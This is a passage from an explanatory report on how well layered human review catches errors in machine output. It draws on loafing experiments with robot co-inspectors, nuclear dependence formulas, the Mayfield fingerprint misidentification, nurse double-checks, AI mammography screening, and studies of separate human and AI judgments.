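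Loafing doesn't always appear when one check follows another. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, looked for it in industrial inspection, where technicians use scans to find flaws in metal parts without damaging them. Her two experiments involved 84 people who knew the field: 63 trainees, 12 researchers and nine instructors. They marked and measured suspicious areas on scans of real components.

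Participants who believed that someone else would repeat their inspection put in as much effort as those working alone. Those who checked second, after learning that the first inspector was more experienced, did better at the task, although Bertović had expected them to ease off. She suggests that loafing, social compensation and limitations of the method may all have affected the results.

Three differences from Berlin's other experiments could explain the result. Bertović's second checkers had only heard that their predecessor was good, whereas those in the 2022 experiment had watched the first checker get almost everything right. Trainees may also care more about doing well at their future trade than students do about an imaginary chemical plant, and the model predicts less loafing when a task matters to people. Finally, Bertović's participants had only one task, while the students had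 two others besides checking. No experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so any of them could be the reason.

*Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), a study from the United States, also suggests that a backup can strengthen accountability or obscure it, depending on the backup's status. Conte and Jacobs gave people a routine error-checking task and varied their position in a system with backups. Where people were more accountable, they worked more accurately and spent longer on the task.

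### When the first checker is a machine

In the 2023 experiment, Cymek and colleagues replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students searched photographs of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The photographs were blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the computer could log how much of each board each student examined and for how long.

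Half of the original group worked alone. The others believed that an industrial robot arm called Panda had already inspected their boards and marked the defects in red. They had to find any defects it had missed and remove any mistaken marks. The robot was a prop, but participants saw it move over a tray of boards before the session and heard it working behind a partition.

The session consisted of 320 photographs in four blocks, with 24 defects in each block. In the first three blocks, red marks appeared on every defect. In the last block, five defects had no mark. On average, people working alone found 4.23 of those five and missed 15 percent, while people working after the robot found 3.30 and missed 34 percent.

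The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of .029 seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test gives about .07. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so a one-sided test is defensible, but five defects and 42 people can support only a tentative conclusion.

More surprisingly, the two groups spent about the same time on each board, and both uncovered roughly nine-tenths of it. They also gave similar ratings of how hard they had tried and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people working after the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed.

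Two earlier studies had similar results. In a 2012 study, people working with an automated aid opened the information that exposed its error but did not notice the error, and afterwards they did not know what the information had been. In a 2007 study, most pilots looked at the display that showed their autopilot's mode but did not realize that the mode was wrong for the situation. If people can look without taking anything in, the count of opened readings in the chemical-plant experiment may understate how much a partner reduces real checking. An organization that audits its reviewers by the minutes they spend or the files they open could miss the same problem.

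It isn't clear, though, that this was social loafing. Overlooking a defect because the robot did not mark it is also an omission error, and Skitka's students made many such errors with a computer that nobody had called a teammate. The red marks may also have drawn attention away from unmarked defects, or made a board with one marked defect look finished. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a group that knows the robot has checked the boards but cannot see its marks. If that group also missed more defects, knowing about the earlier check would be enough to explain the extra misses.

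Kathleen Richardson, a professor of the ethics of culture and AI, objects to calling the robot a teammate. In remarks to New Scientist reprinted by the human-resources body SHRM, she argues that workers have always let a tool do what they think it can do. She suspects bad management is more to blame than bad teamwork. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues keep the comparison with human teamwork and extend it to people who follow a machine's recommendations without analyzing them, a definition very close to that of automation bias.

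The choice of words matters because each term suggests a different remedy. If people relax because a teammate shares the responsibility, measuring their individual performance should help, as it did in the chemical plant. If they relax because the machine has nearly always been right, they would need a reason to doubt it, such as regularly seeing it fail. The 2023 experiment tested neither remedy.

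Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In a 2020 experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people packed colored cotton balls into gift bags, alone or with a human or robot partner. They packed as many bags with a partner as alone and made no more mistakes, though those with a robot tended to say they had tried less hard. Unlike a missed defect, a filled bag adds to a visible count of what each person has done.

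In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) asked teams to check published social science for errors. Teams without AI found significantly more major errors than teams with it. Loafing or time spent on the AI's unhelpful suggestions could have contributed, but the study did not measure effort in a way that would separate the two. AI tools have also improved a great deal since then.

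All the Berlin experiments on automation took place in a laboratory, and the researchers expect loafing to be worse at work. Onnasch told Brewer Gillham (2023), in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Participants also know that someone is studying them, which should keep them alert. On the other hand, people loaf more when a task means little to them, and students have little reason to care whether an imaginary plant overheats. Cymek says the next step is to study skilled workers who routinely do such checks in teams with robots.

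### Loafing or a sensible division of labor?

Checking less because someone else is checking can be reasonable. When two pilots split the view during a landing, with one watching the instruments and the other looking out the window, they see more as a crew. This works because each knows what the other is covering, they leave nothing important unwatched, and they use the attention they save for something useful.

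Without such an agreement, even sensible, diligent people can leave gaps. Suppose that a check always catches an error, and that the time and effort it takes are worth one-fifth of the harm it can be expected to prevent. A person working alone should always check. Two people who agree that one of them will check every case also leave no gap. But if they cannot communicate, neither wants to repeat the other's work. Their choices balance when each checks 80 percent of cases, because the partner then skips one case in five, just often enough to make a check worth the effort. Both will skip the same case 4 percent of the time. With three people, each checks only about 55 percent of cases, and nobody checks 9 percent of them.

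Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. It is too simple to describe the Berlin participants, who skipped more than a fifth of the checks even when they were alone. But it shows why even conscientious people may need to agree on who checks what. The partners in the chemical plant could not do so because the experimenters had forbidden them to talk.

Their instructions also made both of them responsible for the monitoring. If an organization relies on two full checks but the second person treats the job as a fallback, it has roughly one check while believing it has two. Treating the job as a fallback would be harmless if everyone knew about it and planned for it.

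In the circuit-board experiment, people who checked boards after a robot found fewer defects than people working alone. They spent just as long on each board and had no other task, so sharing the work with the robot does not look like a useful division of labor, though it may have made the work less tiring.

The chemical plant case is harder to interpret because each participant also handled the chemical orders and the coolant alone. Participants with a partner could reasonably have left some of the monitoring to that person and given those two jobs more attention. Cymek and colleagues recorded performance on both jobs but did not report it. If participants with partners did them better, some of what looks like loafing was a decision to focus where they were needed most.

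## How much protection is left when reviewers share the same information?

Two reviewers who rely on the same screen, database or summary can both work hard and still miss the same error. The second may catch something in that material that the first overlooked, but neither can catch an error that the material does not reveal. Nuclear engineers have formulas for estimating how much protection remains. For three reviewers who would each miss 40 percent of false targets alone, the formulas give an estimate of 6 to 40 percent getting past all three, depending on how much one reviewer's miss raises the chance that the next will miss it too.

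### When people see both readings

When the students in Skitka's airplane scenario saw the conflicting computer and gauge readings side by side, their average score was almost exactly 0 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Given the standard deviation of 0.35, the true share of choices that followed the computer was probably between 46 and 55 percent.

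The average combines two groups of students. The most common scores were −0.33 and +0.33, which a student gets by siding with the same source in 12 of the 18 choices. Two reviewers who both lean toward the computer would tend to agree with it and with each other. Skitka gave the students personality tests, but no trait consistently predicted which source a student favored across her three scenarios.

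In the other two scenarios, 69 students imagined driving a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, and 61 imagined supervising a nuclear reactor with a similar conflict. The mean scores were again close to zero, at −0.01 and 0.04. But in these scenarios only one source indicated a problem, and students tended to believe that source, whichever it was. In the reactor scenario, they sided with the computer about 68 percent of the time when it indicated that a shutdown was needed, and about 31 percent of the time when the gauges did. These two tendencies nearly canceled out in the average.

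The students also considered the consequences of a mistake. They were keener to shut down the reactor if leaving it running might release radioactivity. They preferred to stop the car in a safe neighborhood but had no such preference in a dangerous one.

Computer aids usually prompt people to do something, so a preference for action could lead two people to follow a wrong prompt even after both have read the gauges. Skitka suggested this preference as a possible explanation for the commission errors in her flight simulations, but she attributes most of them to people acting before they look at the gauges.

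Skitka finds this encouraging, because she thinks it would be very hard to stop people from discounting evidence they had already seen. But her conclusion is based on comparing the scenarios with the simulations. The students given scenarios had no joystick to handle and no ten-second limit, so they had more time to think as well as more information.

### A second look at the same file

If Skitka is right, a second person prevents commission errors mainly by looking at something the first person has not. A co-pilot who only rereads the computer's message has no new reason to object.

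Rereading the same material can still catch simple oversights. Suppose reviewers check 100 false nominations using one shared file. In 25 cases, nothing in the file reveals the mistake, perhaps because the database behind it is out of date. In the other 75, the mistake is visible, and each reviewer overlooks one in five of those at random. One reviewer lets 40 through: the 25 invisible mistakes and 15 visible ones. A second reviewer brings the total down to 28 and a third to about 26, but no number of reviewers can bring it below 25.

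A second reviewer who works from a separate source can add more protection than a more accurate one who reads the same file as the first reviewer. In this example, the second reader of the same file misses 40 percent of all mistakes but lets through 28 of the first reviewer's 40 misses. A replacement who works from a separate source and misses half of all mistakes, regardless of what the first reviewer missed, would let through only 20.

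### Formulas from nuclear power

In 1983 Swain and Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories published the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which helps analysts estimate how often plant workers will make mistakes. It divides dependence, the degree to which one reviewer's miss makes the next reviewer's miss more likely, into five levels. If N is the chance that a reviewer misses an error when working alone, the formulas give the chance of missing it after the previous reviewer has missed it too:

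| Dependence | Chance of a miss after a miss | If N is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (independence) | N | 40% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 43% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 49% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 70% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Yang and Park (2026) explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the three middle formulas are weighted averages of N and 1. At moderate dependence, for instance, the next reviewer in effect repeats one miss in seven automatically and judges the other six as well as they would alone.

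Swain and Guttmann illustrate the idea with a tax return. If a customer gives a tax firm a wrong but believable record of expenses, the firm cannot check it, and the return will be wrong. For that error, dependence is complete. If the customer also works out the return at home, an arithmetic mistake by the customer does not make one by the firm more likely, so their arithmetic errors are independent. Assigning a single level of dependence to the customer and the firm would hide this difference. Similarly, two analysts may be nearly independent when they count the vehicles in an image and completely dependent when they rely on the same wrong label for a building.

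An example from a reactor safety study shows how much a shared starting point can matter. A technician adjusts three safety instruments using the same test equipment, and has a one in 100 chance of setting that equipment up wrongly. After a wrong setup, the first instrument seems to be off, so the technician adjusts it. The analysts estimated that when the second also seemed to be off, the technician would become suspicious and recheck the setup nine times in ten. Otherwise, the technician would adjust the second and third as well. All three instruments would therefore end up wrong about once in 1,000 times. If the three errors were independent, each with a chance of one in 100, they would coincide only once in a million times.

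Swain and Guttmann advise analysts who lack data to assume more dependence between tasks that are close together in time or place, and between people with similar training, status and responsibilities. If an analyst is unsure between two levels of dependence, they recommend choosing the higher one.

Yang and Park point out that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts still use them unchanged more than forty years later.

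Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from records of students operating a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight example pairs of steps range from about 20 to 100 percent, compared with the handbook's 5 percent for low dependence, about 14 percent for moderate and 50 percent for high. But each estimate is based on only one or two students who failed both steps.

The method probably also exaggerates dependence. It assumes that without any dependence a student would fail a step once in 1,000 times, but students failed some steps far more often. For one pair of steps, the estimated weight is 53 percent. Students failed the later step about a third of the time overall, and using that as the base rate lowers the estimate to about 30 percent.

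Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two steps used different areas of the control interface, a preliminary result that fits Skitka's conclusion about where people look. The same student carried out both steps, so this is only indirect evidence about two people checking each other.

In 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a newer model for working out how a first failure changes the circumstances in which people take later actions. Someone applying it to a sign-off chain might examine how an analyst's mistaken approval changes the file that the lawyer and commander read next.

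### Three reviewers and 100 false targets

Suppose that software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them false, and that three people must approve each one. Each reviewer would miss 40 percent of the false targets when working alone. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real sign-off chain. The handbook's formulas give the number of false targets approved:

| Dependence | After one reviewer | After two | After three |
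|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (independence) | 40 | 16 | 6 |
| Low | 40 | 17 | 7 |
| Moderate | 40 | 19 | 9 |
| High | 40 | 28 | 20 |
| Complete | 40 | 40 | 40 |

At high dependence, the second reviewer misses 70 percent of the 40 false targets that the first let through, which leaves 28. The third misses 70 percent of those, which leaves about 20. The two extra reviewers stop half of the first reviewer's misses, even though they share most of the first reviewer's weaknesses. Removing a layer because it is not independent would let through the errors it still catches. The extra reviewers catch nothing only when dependence is complete.

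Dependence between reviewers increases the rate of shared misses by a larger factor when each reviewer rarely makes mistakes. If each reviewer working alone misses 1 percent of false targets, three independent reviewers would all miss the same one once in a million cases. That rises to about 230 in a million at moderate dependence and about 2,550 at high dependence. An organization that multiplies the error rates of careful reviewers to claim near-perfect safety is therefore relying heavily on their independence.

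A commander who wrongly assumes the reviewers are independent will also trust their signatures too much. If the reviewers approve all 900 genuine targets, about one in 142 approved targets is false when the reviewers' judgments are independent, compared with about one in 24 when they are completely dependent.

The formulas can also overstate the protection from long chains of reviewers. They link each reviewer only to the one immediately before, so every new reviewer removes the same share of the remaining errors. At high dependence, ten reviewers would approve fewer than two of the 100 false targets. But if 25 of those targets look genuine in a file that all ten reviewers use, all 25 will get through.

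### How more guards could mean less security

After the September 11 attacks, experts testifying to Congress called for more guards at US nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. Norman summarizes Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*.

One reason is common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats every layer. Norman gives the example of a DC-10 airliner that had three hydraulic lines for safety, but all three ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. A guard force has a similar weakness if all its members depend on one radio system or one commander. An extra guard can also introduce a new fault by secretly working for the attackers.

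Sagan also expected social loafing among guards who knew others were watching. His remaining reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel better protected. Norman mentions drivers who go faster once they have seat belts, and operators who run a machine past its first limit because they expect a backup detector to catch any problem. In a sign-off chain, a unit might forward more doubtful nominations because three people will check them. If the number of false nominations doubled to 200, three reviewers at high dependence would approve about 39 of them, almost as many as the 40 a single reviewer would have approved from the original 100.

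Cymek and colleagues report that Sagan assumed each added person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15 percent through loafing. By his calculation, crews of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but reliability declines in larger crews and eventually falls below that of a single operator.

That result is sensitive to what "15 percent" means. The table starts from one person who misses one problem in ten and shows how often the whole crew would miss a problem:

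| Crew size | No loafing | Each addition costs everyone 15 percentage points | Each addition costs everyone 15% of their remaining reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 16.8% | 4.2% |

If each added member lowers each member's detection rate by 15 percentage points, a crew of five does worse than one person, which roughly matches Sagan's conclusion. If each addition lowers the rate by 15 percent of what remains, a crew does worse only once it reaches eleven members. Both results depend on the assumption that effort keeps falling with every new member, which the Berlin experiments did not test because they compared only individuals and pairs. Both calculations also leave out common-mode error, since they assume that the guards' misses are otherwise independent.

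Cymek and colleagues also cite Clarke's (2005) work on human redundancy to support the point that adding people does not improve safety as straightforwardly as adding parts, because people know about each other. Two reviewers with separate screens and databases would therefore still not be independent if each made less effort because of the other.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. This shows that the argument is coherent, but a simulation cannot measure how often real guard forces fail this way.

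In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn accepts Sagan's concerns and adds some of his own. For example, a larger force might weaken guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cites interviews with guards as some evidence that this happened at some US plants after the NRC ordered tighter security. But he argues that such effects show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit, and he notes that Sagan acknowledges this.

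### When does another reviewer make matters worse?

A new reviewer makes matters worse if their presence causes more errors than they catch. Loafing and dependence can combine to produce this result even when neither would do so alone. The table shows how high each person's miss rate could rise, once they have a partner, before the pair approved more false targets than one person working alone:

| Dependence | One person alone misses 40% | One person alone misses 10% |
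|---|---|---|
| Zero (independence) | 63% | 32% |
| Moderate | 60% | 27% |
| High | 52% | 17% |
| Complete | 40% | 10% |

Participants in the chemical-plant experiment made about a quarter fewer full cross-checks when they had a partner. Suppose the reviewers who miss 40 percent of false targets alone eased off as much, and each caught a quarter fewer false targets as a result. Each would then miss 55 percent. At moderate dependence, a pair would approve about 34 of 100 false targets, still fewer than the 40 that one person would approve alone. At high dependence, the pair would approve about 43, slightly more than one person. For reviewers who miss only 10 percent alone, the same loss of effort would make a pair worse than one person at every level of dependence.

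These thresholds assume that both reviewers ease off equally. An organization could prevent much of this by keeping the first reviewer from knowing whether a second will follow, or by holding each reviewer separately accountable. The second reviewer would then add some protection even at high dependence.

Extra review can also do harm by getting in the way of the work. Norman adds this to Sagan's list as the "dedicated worker" problem, in which conscientious employees prop open locked doors and write down long passwords to get their jobs done. Reviewers with a long queue might likewise approve files in batches. A layer that adds enough delay could therefore make the existing reviewers less careful, even if nobody is relying on a colleague to catch mistakes.

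The time and money for another reviewer might also be better spent on preventing errors before review. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) argues that the most effective safety measures remove a hazard or make it much less likely by means other than redundancy. One of its examples is a pair of connectors shaped so that they can't be wired up wrongly. For machine-nominated targets, the equivalent would be correcting the database or the software so that fewer false nominations reach the reviewers. In the three-reviewer example, halving the number of false nominations halves the number of them approved at every level of dependence. Adding a fourth reviewer would reduce the number approved by 30 percent at high dependence and not at all at complete dependence.

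## Has layered review of machine output worked better in other professions?

Layered review has worked better in some professions, though rarely because of the number of reviewers alone. In 2004, four fingerprint examiners agreed on the wrong man after a computer search returned his prints as a possible match. Nurses who check drugs in pairs usually repeat each other's check, and observers found no significant benefit from that. Researchers got better results by combining judgments that a person and an AI had made separately. This was about four and a half percentage points more accurate than giving the person the AI's advice, but less accurate in the cases where the AI was wrong.

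### A fingerprint that four examiners misjudged

After the Madrid train bombings of March 11, 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from a plastic bag. Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, searched for it in a database with the prints of more than 47 million people. The computer returned a list of candidates, and Green decided the print belonged to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6 and secretly held him for two weeks (Ryan, 2006, *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*). The FBI released him when Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man named Daoud.

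The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes what each reviewer knew and did:

| Reviewer | What he or they already knew | What he or they did |
|---|---|---|
| Green, first examiner | The computer's candidates | Charted 15 points of agreement |
| Massey, a retired examiner on contract, who formally verified the match | That an FBI colleague had made the identification | Waited for the original inked prints, then agreed, leaving no notes on his reasoning |
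| Wieners, unit chief | Green's and Massey's conclusions | Reviewed their results without a complete examination of his own, and agreed |
| Moses, an expert appointed by the court | The FBI's identification | Examined the prints and agreed |
| Spanish police examiners | The FBI's identification | Disagreed, and later identified Daoud |

The two men's fingerprints were unusually similar. Ten of the 15 features that Green charted, such as points where a ridge ends or splits, had close counterparts in both men's prints. The Inspector General found no earlier report of more than eight or nine such features matching in sequence between different people. A database search makes this kind of coincidence more likely because it looks for the closest matches among millions of prints. One fingerprint examiner recalled 25 to 30 mistaken identifications from his 14 years on a certification board, and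 all but one had started with a computer search. Nobody counted the correct identifications that started the same way, so these figures don't give an error rate.

The other five features did not exist on Daoud's finger. Before seeing Mayfield's print, Green had marked seven features for the search. Afterwards he changed his reading of five of them to fit Mayfield's print better, and in four of those cases his first reading had been right. The extra features also raised his count to 15, so he did not need the supervisor's written approval that FBI policy required for any identification based on fewer than 12 points. Requiring approval might not have helped, because the supervisor would probably have been Wieners.

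This error was visible in the prints, unlike the errors that no reader of a file could see. Part of the Madrid print had no counterpart in Mayfield's, which the examiners explained as a second touch of the bag. Two features were 1.52 millimeters apart in the Madrid print but 1.09 millimeters apart in Mayfield's. The examiners' own rule required them to rule him out if they could not explain even one difference. They had a plausible explanation for each difference, but the match depended on too many such explanations.

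Experts disagreed about whether knowing the earlier answer led the reviewers to accept it. Several members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought that this knowledge had "tainted" the later checks. Wieners admitted that it had biased his. The Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that it had biased Massey, who declined to be interviewed. The Inspector General also gave weight to the fact that Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to please, made the same mistake.

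Moses's mistake shows that the error could happen without pressure from colleagues. It is weaker evidence about blind review, because Moses also knew the FBI's answer. He later described how his "mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". None of the reviewers who came after Green made a blind check.

Verifiers at the FBI almost never refused to confirm an examiner's identification. Wieners had not had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Either the examiners were very careful or the verifiers were not catching many of their errors.

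Outside reviewers caught the error, but the FBI treated their objection as something to rebut. The Spanish examiners reported a negative result on April 13, more than three weeks before the arrest. Two days later, the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in the match, without having asked the Spanish examiners for their reasons. Wieners then flew to Madrid to explain the FBI's position. By this time the FBI examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners conceded that they might have looked again more skeptically if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman".

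The order in which a computer lists possible matches can also influence a fingerprint examiner's judgment. In a 2012 experiment, researchers inserted 3,680 candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the true match. Examiners were more likely to overlook the match when it was lower on the list. They also made more false identifications near the top, even when the right print was further down. A second examiner who gets the same ranked list is exposed to the same influence.

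Combining the separate judgments of examiners and software can improve results. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a face recognition test in which researchers combined one examiner's responses with those of the best algorithm. The combination made no errors, a better result than a single examiner or the algorithm achieved alone.

### Two nurses and one dose

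Medication checks show what can happen to a compulsory second check in everyday work, although most don't involve a machine's recommendation. In an independent check, the second nurse goes back to the original order and compares it with the prepared dose. In a primed check, the first nurse's words or actions influence the second, for example when the first holds up a syringe and asks the second to confirm that it contains five milligrams.

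*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes a direct-observation study by Westbrook and colleagues. Nurses did more than 90 percent of the required double-checks, but only about 1 percent of checks were fully independent. Most were primed, and primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A hospital that audited signatures would have seen nearly full compliance. The study is weak evidence about independent checks, because the observers saw so few.

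*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's units, gives one reason for primed checks. Two nurses had to sign for each drug, and a primed check satisfied that rule when staff and time were short. Some nurses also saw no point in a second check of a familiar drug. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That nurse would usually be correct, which makes the habit hard to break.

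*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* shows two ways a double-check can fail. In 29 cases, staff ordered or prepared a drug incorrectly and a double-check took place before they gave it, but all 29 errors reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses reviewed the incorrect step together and did not notice the error. In the other 15, the check apparently never covered that step. A checklist might help with skipped steps, but not when nurses look at the error and accept it. Skipped steps seem to be common. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

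Other studies are more favorable to double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates it with a 30 percent lower risk of omitted doses, which occurred in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions. A hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, linked double-checking to lower odds of harmful errors. Neither study assigned the checks at random, so the double-checked drugs or the wards that handled them may have differed in other ways.

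*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian newborn units. Units that double-checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked everything. But units with no double-check did not report significantly more errors than units that checked everything. If the checks explained the difference, the units without any should have reported the most errors. Units may instead differ in how readily they report their mistakes.

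An earlier systematic review, cited in the intensive-care study, found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies it covered had not established how often the checks were independent. Hospitals therefore have evidence that primed checks do little, but not much evidence on whether the independent checks their policies describe work.

### Reading mammograms with AI

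A second reader of mammograms can catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms. Suppose two radiologists each find 75 percent of cancers and wrongly flag 4 percent of healthy women, and their errors are independent. If either one can call a woman back for tests, they find 94 percent of cancers and wrongly recall about 8 percent of healthy women. If both must agree, they wrongly recall almost no healthy women but find only 56 percent of cancers. Many programs therefore have radiologists discuss the cases they disagree on.

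Showing both readers the same AI suggestion can undo much of the benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below is calculated, on the assumption that two readers see the same wrong suggestion and that their errors are otherwise independent:

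| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Two readers would both be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 64% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 30% |

Part of the gap between the two middle columns exists because correct suggestions helped readers, so the gap overstates the harm done by wrong ones. The experimenters also made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong, so the rates should not be applied to a working screening program. But the table shows that experience reduced the effect without removing it, and that adding a second very experienced reader would still leave nearly a third of these errors.

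AI can also change the balance between missed cancers and false alarms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists double-read a set of mammograms with an unusually high share of cancers. With AI support, their sensitivity (the share of cancers they flagged) fell by 7 percent, while their specificity (the share of healthy women they cleared) rose by 28 percent. Mean reading time for the pair fell from 21 seconds to 13. Without AI, these radiologists had flagged women more readily than the original screeners of the same images, so the AI may partly have returned them to ordinary practice.

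The strongest result in favor of AI comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The radiologists could see the AI's marks. Results published in 2025 showed that AI screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, a gain of 29 percent. False alarms affected 1.5 percent of women with AI and 1.4 percent without, and radiologists made 44 percent fewer readings with AI. A follow-up published in 2026 found no more cancers surfacing between screenings in the AI group than in the double-reading group, which suggests that the reduced reading did not cause more cancers to be missed.

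The Swedish radiologists could see the AI's assessments, so the trial is a counterexample to the idea that review works only when people and machines judge separately. Instead of having every scan read twice, the program assigned second readers to the scans most likely to show cancer. The trial showed that the AI's help outweighed any harm from its mistakes, but it did not measure how radiologists behaved when the AI was wrong.

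### Separate judgments with a human tiebreaker

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a way to keep human and AI judgments separate. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they differ, a second person who has not seen the case before breaks the tie. The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice before making the final decision. They recombined more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to faked videos, rather than running new sessions.

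Separate judgments did better in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall, but the average hides a trade:

| | When the AI was right (77% of cases) | When the AI was wrong (23%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of separate judgments, compared with advice | 10.4 points higher | 11.9 points lower |
| Tiebreaker sided with the AI | 71% | 53% |
| Advised person who had disagreed switched to the AI's answer | 34% | 20% |

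People who had already made up their minds mostly ignored the AI, whether it was right or wrong. A tiebreaker had no earlier answer to defend and was more willing to accept the AI's correct judgments. But when the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker did no better than chance. Berger and colleagues found that people and the AI tended to make similar choices in these cases, even though neither had seen the other's answer. Blind review can't prevent this, because a case that is hard for the AI may be hard for people too.

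The arrangement also fails when the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, because once they agree, nobody else looks at the case.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With the AI right 77 percent of the time, by the figures in the table, separate judgments lose their advantage if following a wrong machine judgment is about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. It could easily be that much worse when the machine judges that a person is a lawful target. In breast screening, a wrong "healthy" and a wrong "cancer" do very different harm, so the answer would depend on which error the AI tends to make.

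A tiebreaker was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, which is less work than having two people judge everything. An organization can also save its best people for the disputed cases. Compared with receiving AI advice, the least accurate people gained 17 points when a highly accurate person broke their ties, and lost about one point when the tiebreaker was as weak as they were. In one dataset, people had to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51 percent of the time. Separate judgments did worse there than some versions of AI advice with explanations, because the tiebreakers were almost guessing.

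### Groups that share an AI adviser

Unlike the last two arrangements, the one Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* let people talk to each other. They asked 93 people working alone and 92 groups of two or three to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used, and the groups had to reach a consensus in a chatroom.

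Groups were right 57.8 percent of the time and individuals 55.3 percent, which is not a significant difference. But groups were significantly more likely to follow the program, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Judging from the chat logs, one reason may be that some groups used the program to settle arguments. One member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

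A rough calculation shows how much that habit could explain. It assumes that each member leans toward the program as often as a person working alone, and independently of the others. Three members then decide by majority, and two members who disagree go with the program:

| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, observed | 53% | 37% |
| Groups, observed | 68% | 24% |
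| Groups, calculated: majority rules and ties go to the program | 65% | 23% |
| Groups, calculated: any member can overrule the program | 21% | 68% |

The third row comes close to the real groups' results, so the groups may have relied on the program more without any member trusting it more. The calculation can't prove this, because other habits could produce the same totals. The last row shows what the same people might have done if one objection had been enough to reject the advice. Far less wrong advice would have got through, but the groups would also have rejected two-thirds of the right advice.

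Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in overall confidence, but groups were somewhat more confident when they correctly overruled the program (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Groups also gave the program more of the credit for correct decisions than individuals did, but did not blame it more for wrong ones.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found the opposite effect on reliance. Forty-six students solved 19 logic puzzles alone or in teams of four, with help from a simulated chatbot that gave six wrong answers. Teams' final answers were 75 to 79 percent correct, compared with 69 percent for individuals. Teams abandoned correct answers after wrong advice less often than individuals did. Yet people in teams reported significantly more trust in the chatbot at the end.

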